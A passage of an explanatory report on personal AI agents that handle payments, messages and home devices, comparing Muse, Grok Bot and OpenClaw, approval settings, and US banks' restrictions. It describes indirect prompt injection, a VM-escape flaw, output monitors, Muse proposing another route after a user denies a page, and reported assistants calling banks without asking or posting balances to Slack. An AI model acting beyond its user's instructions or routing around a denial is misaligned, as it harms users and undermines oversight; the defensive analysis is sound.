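# Personal AI assistants that control payments, messages and home devices: financial loss, impersonation and physical harm

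## What personal assistants can now do with money, messages and homes

A personal AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts and devices. It is built around a large language model, which is software trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model, but where a chatbot can suggest a flight, an assistant can also book it, pay for it, email the itinerary to the traveller's sister and, in a house with the right equipment, turn the heating down for the week. Makers and journalists usually call such a system a "personal agent" or an "AI agent".

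At the start of 2026, most users of these assistants were hobbyists. By the autumn, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, was offering one free to adults in the United States. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that giving an assistant more access makes it both more interesting and more dangerous.

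### From a request to an action

On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an assistant by giving it a list of tools and connecting it to software that acts on its output. A tool is an action the software can carry out, such as searching an inbox, opening a web page, charging a wallet or setting a thermostat. Each tool comes with a written description of what it does and what details it needs.

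Suppose a parent writes, "Check whether we've paid for the school trip, and pay if we haven't." The software gives the model this sentence and the list of tools. The model produces a line of text that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case an inbox search for "school trip". The software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and calls for the browser to open the payment link in the school's email. The page shows that £35 is due, so the model calls the wallet. The software may insert an approval here, a step at which the assistant shows an intended action and waits for the user to accept it. Once the payment goes through, the software adds the receipt to the text and the model writes a short report to the parent.

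Nobody wrote those steps out in advance. The language model lets an assistant look for the information it needs and finish a task without step-by-step instructions, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Assistants also tend not to show users the steps, for convenience, so they can misinterpret an ambiguous request without the user seeing it, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper that carried a Wall Street Journal report on early users.

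### Capability and authority

Capability is what an assistant's model can work out, such as how to find the cheapest fare or word a complaint. Authority is what the assistant can do in the world through its accounts, permissions and devices. To empty a bank account, an assistant needs the login, but a mediocre model is enough.

Meta tells British users of its assistant, Muse, that they can let it read their email without allowing it to send any. This is read-only access, which is permission to see information in an account but not to change anything or move money. Muse can draft the same letter under either setting. Turning on sending doesn't make the model more capable, but it lets the assistant email other people, such as the user's boss.

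An assistant usually gets its authority from a credential (a password, login code or digital token) that lets its holder act as the account's owner. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that users may misconfigure permissions and give an assistant more authority than they realise, which attackers can exploit. Some products also widen access by default. Muse automatically connects to a person's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if they are in the same Meta Accounts Centre, though it can access only what that person can see.

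An assistant with read-only access to a bank account can't move money, but if it can also post to a work chat, it can publish the balance there. Permissions can combine this way even across assistants that a user thinks of as separate. For example, all of a user's Grok Bots (assistants made by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company) share one cloud computer, including its files, browser sessions and logins, and SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* warns customers not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

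### The assistants in use in late 2026

The developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Anyone can inspect and change its code. Add-ons called "skills" let it read files, browse the web or run commands. OpenClaw itself chooses which skills to use and how to combine them, and Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran told Goldman that it has no rules.

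Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw but runs it in the cloud, with a separate virtual machine for each user. Muse opened to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom in November. People message it in its own app or, in the American version, in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. Grok Bot came out on 11 August, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of workers that sign in to the tools a person already uses. It can run scheduled jobs while the owner's laptop is shut. Instinct, from the small company Spear Street Technology, was still invitation-only in September. Its users text it as they would a friend, and it draws on their email, messages, calendar, location, audio and screen, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site.

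| Assistant | Money | Messages | Home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes, through a linked wallet | Yes | Yes, with an add-on |
| Muse | Yes, with approval of each purchase | Yes, if the user lets it send | Yes, according to Meta |
| Grok Bot | Yes, and a saved card needs no separate approval | Yes, including phone calls | Not documented by the maker |
| Instinct | Yes | Yes | Not documented |

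All four can pay through Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, Muse uses the customer's saved payment method at the roughly one million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases, Stripe says, the customer approves the total in the chat and Muse never receives the underlying card details. Stripe's example for OpenClaw is an assistant that checks for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays the deposit.

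Grok Bot also has a second way to pay, with looser terms. A customer can save a card in the product's "Vault", and SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* states that the card is then filled in at checkout without a separate approval each time. In chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see the card's number and security code so that it can type them in. Customers who want to approve every payment have to avoid saving a card. Buyers who compare feature lists would miss this difference, because "can make payments" covers quite different arrangements.

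People who receive a message may not know that an assistant sent it. Grok Bot has its own email address, which gives recipients some clue. Its phone calls also identify themselves as coming from a virtual assistant on the customer's behalf, according to the *Grok Bot Terms* from Cursor, the software company whose accounts the product uses. But Grok Bot can also sign in to the user's own inbox, and when an assistant works from there, recipients may have no clue that a machine is involved. Muse can handle a whole correspondence. A mother in Austin told the Journal's reporter that it had drafted and sent a text to every parent invited to her son's paintball party, with a release form to sign.

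Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the assistant will check with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Under the British version of the rules, purchases need approval every time, but users may let Muse take steps in other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. SpaceXAI's assistant sends an email that the user requests in chat once an automated check allows it, but an email prompted by a scheduled routine or an incoming message stays a draft until the user presses Send.

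There is less evidence about homes. The clearest is for OpenClaw, though it comes from a user and not from the project. Lobster's *HomeKit Smart Home Control*, a guide to one OpenClaw set-up, explains how a plugin lets the assistant control lights, locks, thermostats and blinds through HomeKit, Apple's system for home devices. For Muse, Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Meta as saying that the assistant can reach smart-home apps along with email, payments and health. There is no comparable evidence that Grok Bot can control home devices. When Scott, a user of the Home Assistant forum, asked how to connect Grok Bot to Home Assistant, someone suggested a method but did not use Grok themselves.

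OpenAI, Google and Amazon are building on products that many people already have. Stripe has announced a partnership with Google that will let businesses sell to consumers inside the Gemini app and Google's AI Mode search. Stripe had earlier announced a similar partnership with OpenAI. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency company, offers a payment tool called PayBox for ChatGPT, Claude and the Grok chat app (a different product from Grok Bot). The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that PayBox customers choose between an "always ask" mode, which requires approval of every transaction, and an "autonomous" mode. People have long used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to switch on lights and order goods.

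Payment companies have been preparing for assistants to complete purchases themselves. The effort began in April 2025, when Visa launched a scheme that gives assistants a token in place of the customer's card number and Mastercard introduced a service called Agent Pay (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, Circle, which issues a digital dollar, released wallets that let assistants spend money within preset rules.

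### Three harms and three routes to them

Financial harm is a loss of money or an unwanted debt, and it can be as small as a restaurant fee. Annica Benning, an Instinct user in San Francisco, told the Journal that her assistant had booked a table for an evening when she had other plans. She said she then had to get the assistant to ask the restaurant to waive a no-show charge of $50 a head.

Relational harm is damage to a person's standing with others, caused by messages sent in their name or by private facts reaching the wrong people. Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, gave a Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts and later learned from an employee that his balances were visible in the company's Slack chat.

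Physical harm is injury to a person or damage to a home. For example, an assistant told to "shut the house down" for a holiday might turn off the heating while an elderly parent is still staying upstairs.

Such cases vary in severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Severity depends largely on how fully and quickly someone can undo the action, and with how much money or effort. For example, a restaurant can waive a fee, but a bank balance revealed to colleagues can't be made private again. Approvals can prevent harm only if they come before the action, and SpaceXAI reminds users in its guidance that an approval does not reverse work already completed.

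Any of these harms can arise because the assistant makes a mistake, as it did for Benning and Mac. An outsider may also hijack the assistant, causing it to use its authority against its user. Or someone with legitimate access may misuse it, such as a former partner who still has the login for the front door or a customer who uses an assistant to harass somebody. Cursor's terms forbid using Grok Bot's calls for fraud, harassment or impersonation. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not stop a former partner from using a valid password. Legitimate access can also spread further than its owner expects. When a customer shares a "Team Bot" with colleagues, the apps and secrets the owner adds work in every teammate's chat.

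Hijacking usually happens through indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant reads instructions hidden in an email, invitation or web page and follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because tools feed the model outside text together with the user's request, and a language model cannot tell for certain which words came from the user. In the school-trip example, if the school's email had been a forgery containing an instruction to send the family's latest bank statement, that instruction would have reached the model in the same stretch of text as the parent's request. Meta lists the leaking of private data and forced actions on the user's behalf among the possible results. Makers try to separate the user's words from other text by means outside the model. Grok Bot's automated check, for instance, does not count text from an email or a web page as the user's request.

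### How much authority to grant

There are three main views on how much authority an assistant should have. Under the first, an assistant may make payments, send messages and operate devices as long as the user approves each consequential action beforehand. Under the second, which is more cautious, it has read-only access and the user handles every payment, message and command, because neither error nor hijacking can yet be ruled out. Under the third, it may act without asking each time if it stays within a mandate, a signed record of what the user allowed it to buy or pay, with limits such as amount, seller and time. Anyone can later check the assistant's actions against that record.

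## The case for assistants that act once the user approves

Companies that sell assistants able to act for their users begin their case with chores that people put off. Meta's examples for British users are chasing a refund, renewing car insurance and keeping on top of the school calendar. These jobs are easy to understand, but they drag on because each involves small steps spread over days. A chatbot can write a good refund letter, but the customer still has to find the order number, send the letter, notice a week later that nobody has replied and write again. The companies say an assistant is worth having because it does all of this. They argue that the risk becomes acceptable once engineers isolate the assistant and the user approves the important steps.

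### The argument from usefulness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the broadest case in an August 2026 essay, describing an assistant that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life, as Fortune reported (Osmonbekov, 2026). In its launch post for Muse, Meta claims more narrowly that people get better results with less effort, such as a higher price for a used car or a lower bill. Users could check this for themselves. Muse can fill in forms and negotiate, and much of any gain plausibly comes from persistence. A program can easily send a phone company a tenth message, when a person may have given up after two went unanswered.

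So far the evidence for these gains is mostly anecdotal. One Meta employee wrote in an internal post that Muse had been so useful with travel logistics that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The post is one tester's opinion of their employer's product and doesn't measure hours or money saved, and colleagues reported serious failures in the same week.

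Requiring approval also makes an assistant somewhat less useful. Suppose a user wants concert tickets that go on sale overnight and sell out in minutes. A read-only assistant could only report that the sale had opened. Muse could get as far as the checkout, but would then have to wait for the user to wake up and approve the purchase. For a refund or an insurance renewal, waiting a few hours makes almost no difference. The argument from usefulness is therefore strongest for long tasks with few serious steps, and weaker where speed decides the outcome.

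Whether an assistant can complete a task also depends on other businesses. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But Australians can connect Muse to Resy's competitor OpenTable, and Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026) lists retailers such as Kogan and Officeworks as partners.

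Meta has a commercial interest in the argument too. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company is exploring commerce for extra revenue. If Meta earned money from purchases, it would gain more from an assistant that completes them than from one that only suggests them. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence from sources other than Meta.

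### One purchase, layer by layer

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, assumes that any assistant will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta's engineers therefore designed the system as if the assistant might already be under attack, and tried to limit the damage it could do. Meta also publishes the "Agents Rule of Two", a fixed rule for developers that aims to make attacks less severe without relying on the model's judgement alone.

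To see how the layers work, suppose a user in Chicago asks Muse to find and buy a hiking rucksack for under $120. The best offer comes from a small outdoor shop where she already has an account. The shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe's wallet, so Muse will need a card number.

Muse opens the shop's website in a browser on her virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer inside Meta's data centre. Because each user has a separate machine, one user's assistant can't reach another's data. Within the machine, Muse, its tools and its working files run in what Sheasha calls a "runtime cell", while the security services and the more sensitive data sit outside it. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell doesn't have those rights elsewhere on the machine.

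This isolation protects users from one another but does much less to protect a user from her own assistant, because she has deliberately connected her inbox and shopping accounts to it. The isolation can also have flaws. In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reported that Meta's engineers found some shortly before release and hurried to fix them, and that outside researchers have since found other security problems.

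While Muse reads product pages and reviews, separate models check the text going into and out of its main model for signs of indirect prompt injection and other threats. These checks reduce the chance that a hidden instruction will take effect, but some may still get through.

Muse now chooses a rucksack and tries to put it in the basket, which means sending data to the shop. All outgoing traffic has to pass through Sentinel, a separate program that Muse cannot override. Sentinel checks each action against existing permissions and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. If one of the reviews contained a hidden instruction to send her bank statements to a stranger's website, and Muse followed it, Sentinel should find no permission for the transfer and either block it or ask her.

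Sentinel helps less when a harmful action fits a permission the user has already given. If she has let Muse send email without asking each time, a hijacked Muse could use that permission to insult her landlord. Sentinel can also miss ordinary errors for the same reason. An order for the wrong size of rucksack goes to the same shop in the same form as an order for the right one.

To log in to her account at the shop, Muse needs the password, which is kept in a credential store that the model can't read. According to the newsletter AI Central, Muse works with a placeholder, and the system substitutes the real password only when the request leaves for the internet. An attacker who tricked Muse into revealing the password would therefore get only the useless placeholder. The store also saves passwords that the user types into Muse's browser herself.

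Meta extends this protection to connected email, where Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links. Many websites let anyone who can open a person's inbox set a new password, so without this rule, permission to read a user's email could also give access to her other accounts. The rule probably also means that when a shop emails a login code, the user has to enter it herself.

The credential store prevents theft of the password, but not misuse of the account. Once Muse has logged in, it can do whatever the shop allows the user to do, within the limits that Sentinel and the approvals impose. The store also doesn't hide other private information in the user's inbox, such as a medical letter or a bank balance.

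At checkout, Muse shows the user what it is about to buy and waits for approval. David Singleton, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, has said that these prompts go directly to the user without passing through the model. This should make it harder for a hijacked Muse to disguise a $900 purchase as a $90 one. Users can stop an unwanted purchase if they read the prompt and recognise the problem. The prompt won't help if the item is cheaper elsewhere, the shop's photographs are misleading or the user taps "Allow" out of habit.

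Once she approves, Link issues its single-use card number, so the shop doesn't receive her real one either. If criminals later break into the shop's records, they can't use the number they find, and a hijacked Muse can't reuse it for a second purchase. But if the shop is fake and she has approved the payment, the fraudster keeps her money unless she can recover it through Link's purchase protection or some other route.

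The order then appears in a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, along with the permissions she has granted it. The record may help her notice a mistake in time to cancel, but it doesn't prevent mistakes.

Together, the layers protect well against the theft of passwords and card numbers, and they make it hard for one user's assistant to reach another user's data. They protect less well against plausible mistakes. If the assistant chooses the wrong rucksack, at a fair price from a real shop, the purchase passes every automatic check, and only the user can catch the error when reading the approval request. Messages have less protection than payments, because a one-time card limits the loss to roughly what the user approved, while nothing similar limits how far an email can spread or how much offence it can cause.

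### What needs approval, and for how long

Under the British rules that Meta published in November 2026, the user approves every purchase but can give longer-lasting permission for other tasks. Each permission covers only what the user approved, and the user can withdraw it at any time.

The choices appear on cards in the chat, and a single card shows only some of them. Starry Hope's hands-on guide, *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), lists the options from Meta's help page.

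| Choice | What Muse may then do |
|---|---|
| Allow once | Take this action one time |
| Allow for this task | Take this type of action until the task ends |
| Allow for this site | Take this type of action on this website in future without asking |
| Always allow | Take this type of action in this connected app in future without asking |
| Deny | Nothing this time, though it may ask again |

Two settings determine how often the cards appear, and both start at the less strict level, according to Starry Hope. In connected apps, Muse asks before actions that may share the user's information or make important changes. In its browser, it asks when an action may share information or the website is unfamiliar. Users can switch either setting to "Always ask". Meta promotes Muse as a product anyone can use without technical experience, so many users will probably never change these settings.

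Even under the strict setting, "Always ask", one approval can cover several websites. In one test, the guide's author gave Muse a research question and received one card, which named the first website Muse meant to visit. A single "Allow" then covered every site it opened for that task. In another test, the author denied access to a page, and Muse offered to try again differently. The guide warns that after a refusal, Muse may suggest another way to reach the same page, such as fetching the text without the browser. A denial stops only one request, so the user has to read the next suggestion just as carefully.

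Meta's executives defended the looser defaults to Axios, saying that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which would weaken the protection. Muse therefore asks before sensitive actions but lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it shifts part of the decision from the user to Meta, whose software has to classify actions as sensitive or not.

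That sorting matters most outside shopping. Sheasha says people can connect Muse to systems that include their car and home. Meta's fixed rule requires approval for every purchase, whatever the amount, but a command to a thermostat or a door lock seems to fall among the other tasks, for which users can grant lasting permission. Muse may still treat some of these commands as important changes and ask first. Even so, a user must approve a $12 phone case every time but might be able to give lasting permission to turn off the heating, which could do far more harm in January.

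### Approval rules at other companies

The large developers agree that protection should come in layers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) groups the practices they share under the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools) and the tools. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so Muse's general design is close to what the industry agrees on. The brief ends with technical problems that still need research.

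Companies agree less on when to ask the user, most clearly where money is involved. Muse users can't turn off approval for purchases, but Grok Bot customers can by saving a card, and PayBox customers can by choosing its autonomous mode. When people use PayBox from ChatGPT or Claude, PayBox sets at least part of the approval rule, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic require of their own products. Two people using the same model could therefore have quite different protection.

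Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, used to ask for permission at each turn. Anthropic says it came to see this method as fallible because users approved nearly every prompt and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. The company has since built an "auto mode" that automates some of the approvals.

Anthropic and Meta both worry that users will approve requests reflexively, and both respond by asking for approval less often. But a programmer can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, while an email may already have been read. A rule that works well for code may therefore be too loose for a personal assistant. Meta is more cautious on this point because it requires the user to approve each purchase.

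### Employee access and admitted mistakes

Muse's isolation keeps other users out of a person's virtual machine, but it doesn't keep Meta out. Company policy bars employees from looking inside, but Singleton has acknowledged that access would be technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta's promise to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems is also "a policy rather than a property of the system", as Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Both protections therefore depend on Meta keeping its policies and its employees following them.

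Trust is a particular problem for Meta. AI Central points out that Meta released Muse 13 days after agreeing to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children.

Meta plans to address this objection with a version called Muse Confidential VM, but the objection stands until that version ships. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta could not read the contents. Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, to design it, and has promised independent security audits. At the launch in September, Meta said the encrypted version would arrive before the end of the year. In its November announcement for Australia, Meta still described Muse as running on the ordinary Secure VM and didn't mention the encrypted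 one.

To keep Meta from reading a user's affairs, the confidential version would also need to encrypt data that leaves the virtual machine. Sheasha explains that Muse sends out limited data for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical data about how the system is working). Encryption would not prevent a mistaken purchase or a hijacking of the assistant, because Muse itself must still be able to read the user's email and use the user's accounts.

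Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that it is "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake", but said Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe as it could make it. Meta delayed a planned April release to improve security, and Shah said the extra work brought Muse up to "the minimum bar" for public release. Sheasha expects the safety systems to make errors much rarer and much less damaging.

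These aims are reasonable, but Sheasha's statement is a forecast by the product's maker, and Shah's minimum bar means little to a user who doesn't know what Meta measured. Meta's public reward scheme is firmer evidence of good faith. It pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws. Rewards this large suggest that Meta takes such attacks seriously and believes some may succeed.

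The makers' case also relies on the user's consent, but users can accept risks only for themselves. People who write to a Muse user haven't agreed to let an assistant read their emails, and they may be harmed if it forwards one to the wrong person. Meta says it does not link information about such people to any Meta account or store it in a way that would reasonably allow the company to identify them. This limits what Meta can learn about them but does not stop Muse from sending their words to someone else with its user's permission.

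## The case for letting assistants look but not act

Banks need to know whether a payment instruction really comes from the customer. In October 2026, several of the largest American banks and brokers decided that assistants made this too hard to judge. Most still let customers share balances and transactions with an assistant, but they want a person to move the money.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, set out the policy on an earnings call on 13 October, saying that letting in any outside assistant is "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). But he also said on the call that JPMorgan uses assistants internally and is "not against agents or for agents" (ABC Money, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*, 2026).

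### Why banks want a person to make the transfer

Suppose a customer gives an assistant her banking password and asks it to find out why she is overdrawn. The assistant finds a forgotten gym membership and moves $400 out of her savings to cover the shortfall. The bank sees only a correct password and an ordinary transfer, just as it would if she had made the transfer herself or told the assistant to make it.

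According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an assistant that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record of what it did. It also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check (often a code sent to a phone) meant to show that the customer is present. La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes* adds that the bank cannot find out what the customer asked the assistant to do, or prove later what she authorised.

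Approvals like those Meta requires for Muse don't solve this problem for the bank, because they happen in Meta's app. A bank that relied on such approvals would have to trust the rules of every company that makes an assistant, including companies that let users turn approvals off.

The banks' argument holds even if assistants rarely make mistakes. If a million customers each let an assistant make ten transfers a month, and one transfer in 10,000 was wrong, 1,000 transfers would be wrong every month. An assistant that can only read might give bad advice, but the customer can check the advice before acting on it. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. A person would then check each transfer just before a mistake becomes hard to reverse. Google's bar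 on unlocking doors applies similar caution to the home.

### What banks saw in customers' accounts

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that major banks were detecting outside assistants in their customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given the assistant their username and password, Axios reporter Madison Mills says in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. This usually breaks the bank's terms, which require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked assistants contacting their call centres, according to Mint's account of the Axios report.

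A bank can observe those things. The more alarming claim, that some assistants went beyond their instructions, is an inference. Mills said Axios had found evidence of what "appeared to look like" unauthorised actions, including an assistant that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. The bank would know about the call, but to find out whether anyone had asked for it, someone would have to question the customer or read the assistant's instructions. A customer who typed "sort out this charge" might be surprised by a phone call that the assistant treated as part of the task.

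According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell whether an assistant has a customer's authorisation or has gone rogue. This supports the banks' case for caution, but it also makes their evidence that assistants disobey less reliable.

Reuters confirmed only part of what Axios reported. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that banks were blocking assistants from customer accounts, according to Gulf News. But Reuters could not immediately verify the detections Axios reported, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A banking industry source also cautioned Reuters against automatically calling such activity unauthorised when the account holder has shared the login.

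None of these reports identified a confirmed customer loss. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Mills said the assistants were not hacking or draining accounts, and Axios did not say how many accounts were affected. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue assistants on its platforms. According to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily report of blocked attempts and said "it's not many", putting the weekly number in the "tens and twenties". So the banks were mostly acting on what could happen, and some were already planning how to restore customers' access the "day after" a serious incident.

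### What each firm allows

The firms' measures differ more than the headlines suggested.

| Firm | Restriction | What an outside assistant may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside assistants from its platforms | No exceptions reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks assistants it detects logging in with a customer's password | Read data through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts access to accounts and tells customers never to share passwords | Read balances through approved connections |
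| Citi | Bars assistants from logging in or making transactions on its digital platforms | Read limited data through certain approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | No outright ban, but may limit or end access at any time | Act at the customer's own risk |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised assistants | Read balances and do research, once a planned connection is ready |

Wells Fargo is the exception. Its new terms, effective from 24 November, let customers use assistants that act, but make the customer responsible for the results.

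Other firms also changed their terms in the autumn. JPMorgan's new agreement, which bars outside services from logging in with customers' details, took effect on 27 October, according to Durva More in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, though National Law Review had given the date as 1 January 2027. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens revised their terms in November to hold customers responsible for what their assistants do. Smaller banks have been more welcoming. Yang writes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that a customer's choice of bank now makes a big difference to what an assistant can do.

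Some AI companies have also started offering read-only tools. TechRadar reports that Google has added one to Gemini for analysing spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November.

### A shared password and a restricted connection

When a customer shares a bank password with an assistant, the assistant logs in to the bank's website as the customer and can use every function the site offers, such as paying a bill or adding a new payee. The assistant's maker may promise that it will only read account information, but the bank does nothing to enforce that promise. To cut off the assistant's access, the customer has to change the password.

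An assistant can instead use a restricted connection. Muse, for example, connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links banks to financial apps. In the safer version of this arrangement, the customer chooses her bank in the app and signs in on the bank's own login page, so neither Plaid nor the assistant learns her password. She then selects the accounts she wants to share, and the bank issues a token, a digital key that grants only the access she approved.

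When the customer later asks how much she spent on groceries, the assistant sends the bank a request with the token attached. The bank's computers check which accounts and kinds of data the token covers, and return the transactions. If a hijacked assistant asked for a transfer over the same connection, the bank would refuse, because the token doesn't cover transfers. This protection doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, so it works even if someone has tricked the assistant. The customer can also cancel the token without changing her password.

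Mother Jones points out that some people connect to Plaid through their bank's portal, while others give Plaid their login details. In the second case, the bank isn't the one limiting access. A customer therefore can't tell from the provider's name which arrangement she has.

Schwab plans to build its connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so Schwab has to set permissions that let an assistant fetch a balance but not start a transaction.

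### Security and deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep assistants from moving money. American checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent, according to figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, cited in National Law Review. A customer with $10,000 would earn about $10 a year in a checking account and $330 to $500 in an alternative. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an assistant could do it every night. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

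Critics can also point out that banks accept automation when they run it themselves. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep idle cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

Even read-only access has caused commercial disputes. Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته* reported that JPMorgan complained in a 2025 memo that its systems had received 1.89 billion data requests in June, only 13 per cent of them from customers' direct activity. The bank planned fees that could have cost Plaid up to $300 million a year. The two companies later extended their data agreement, and JPMorgan said it would keep customers' access to their data quick and secure.

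The banks have some good replies. A bank that runs its own tool can set the tool's limits and see the customer's instructions. La Opinión, citing Reuters, says several banks are also tightening controls on their own assistants, with separate credentials, limits on running time and emergency off switches. That suggests they are worried about the technology as well as about competitors. JPMorgan's business can withstand AI tools that draw away deposits, according to the headline of 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call. But a bank would probably reassure its investors about this whatever it privately feared.

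Sharing passwords would be dangerous even if every account paid the same interest, so the commercial motive doesn't weaken the case against it. The motive matters more when a bank refuses to build any safe way for an outside assistant to transfer money. JPMorgan has given no timeline for offering one.

### User-directed access with limits

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, responded to the Axios report by saying that most of the activity it described came from customers who had chosen to share their logins. He said sharing logins might break a bank's terms, but the incidents were "in no way cyberattacks". He thinks banks should support assistants that act for their users.

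Sacks partly agrees with the banks. He suggested that banks that want to limit access could give assistants read-only permission, and he called full access with a customer's credentials "a different risk category" that needs care. He and Dimon mainly disagree about whether a bank should start by welcoming these assistants or by keeping them out.

A few firms already let assistants act, but with restrictions. Hong reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer must approve each trade and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money. The American brokerage Robinhood keeps an assistant's funds in a separate account with set limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

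These examples are the best reply to the banks, because they show that a financial firm can enforce limits on actions as well as on reading. A token could in principle allow only transfers of up to $50 to the customer's electricity company. Theo Wasserberg of the financial software company Embat told ABC Money that assistants need this kind of limited mandate, which businesses have long given to people who act on their accounts. A cap would make the worst loss much smaller, though the bank still wouldn't know whether the customer wanted a particular $50 transfer.

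### Ways around a read-only rule

Customers who want an assistant to pay their bills may share their passwords even if the bank tells them not to. Reuters' industry source said banks usually spot and block these transactions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't tell an assistant from a customer. Banks probably catch some assistants and miss others. An assistant that logs in from a distant data centre may stand out, while one that runs on the customer's own laptop, as OpenClaw can, would look more like the customer. Schwab could count only the attempts it blocked, so the total may be higher.

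A good read-only connection would remove one reason to share a password, but only for people who want help understanding their finances. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let an assistant identify itself to a business and show that it acts for a customer. This could help a bank tell assistants from people. The bank would still need to protect itself against malicious programs that pose as legitimate assistants and work out whether an assistant had stayed within its instructions.

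Payment cards offer another way around the rule. A Muse user can connect a bank account through Plaid for reading only and still let Muse shop through Link, so the assistant can spend money even though it can't make bank transfers. JPMorgan has tried to prevent some of this spending by blocking purchases when a customer gives an assistant a credit card number, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November. Assistants can already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi if the customer allows it, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. A user who wants an assistant that can only look therefore has to withhold wallets and cards as well as the bank password.

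Read-only access also does little to keep information private. Through Plaid, Muse users can share their transactions, investments and mortgage details. If an outsider hijacked an assistant that could read this data and send email, they could learn the customer's lender and latest payments and use them to make a fraudulent phone call more convincing. Simple mistakes can expose data too, as Shane Mac found when his bank balances appeared in his company's Slack chat.

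### US rules on access to bank data

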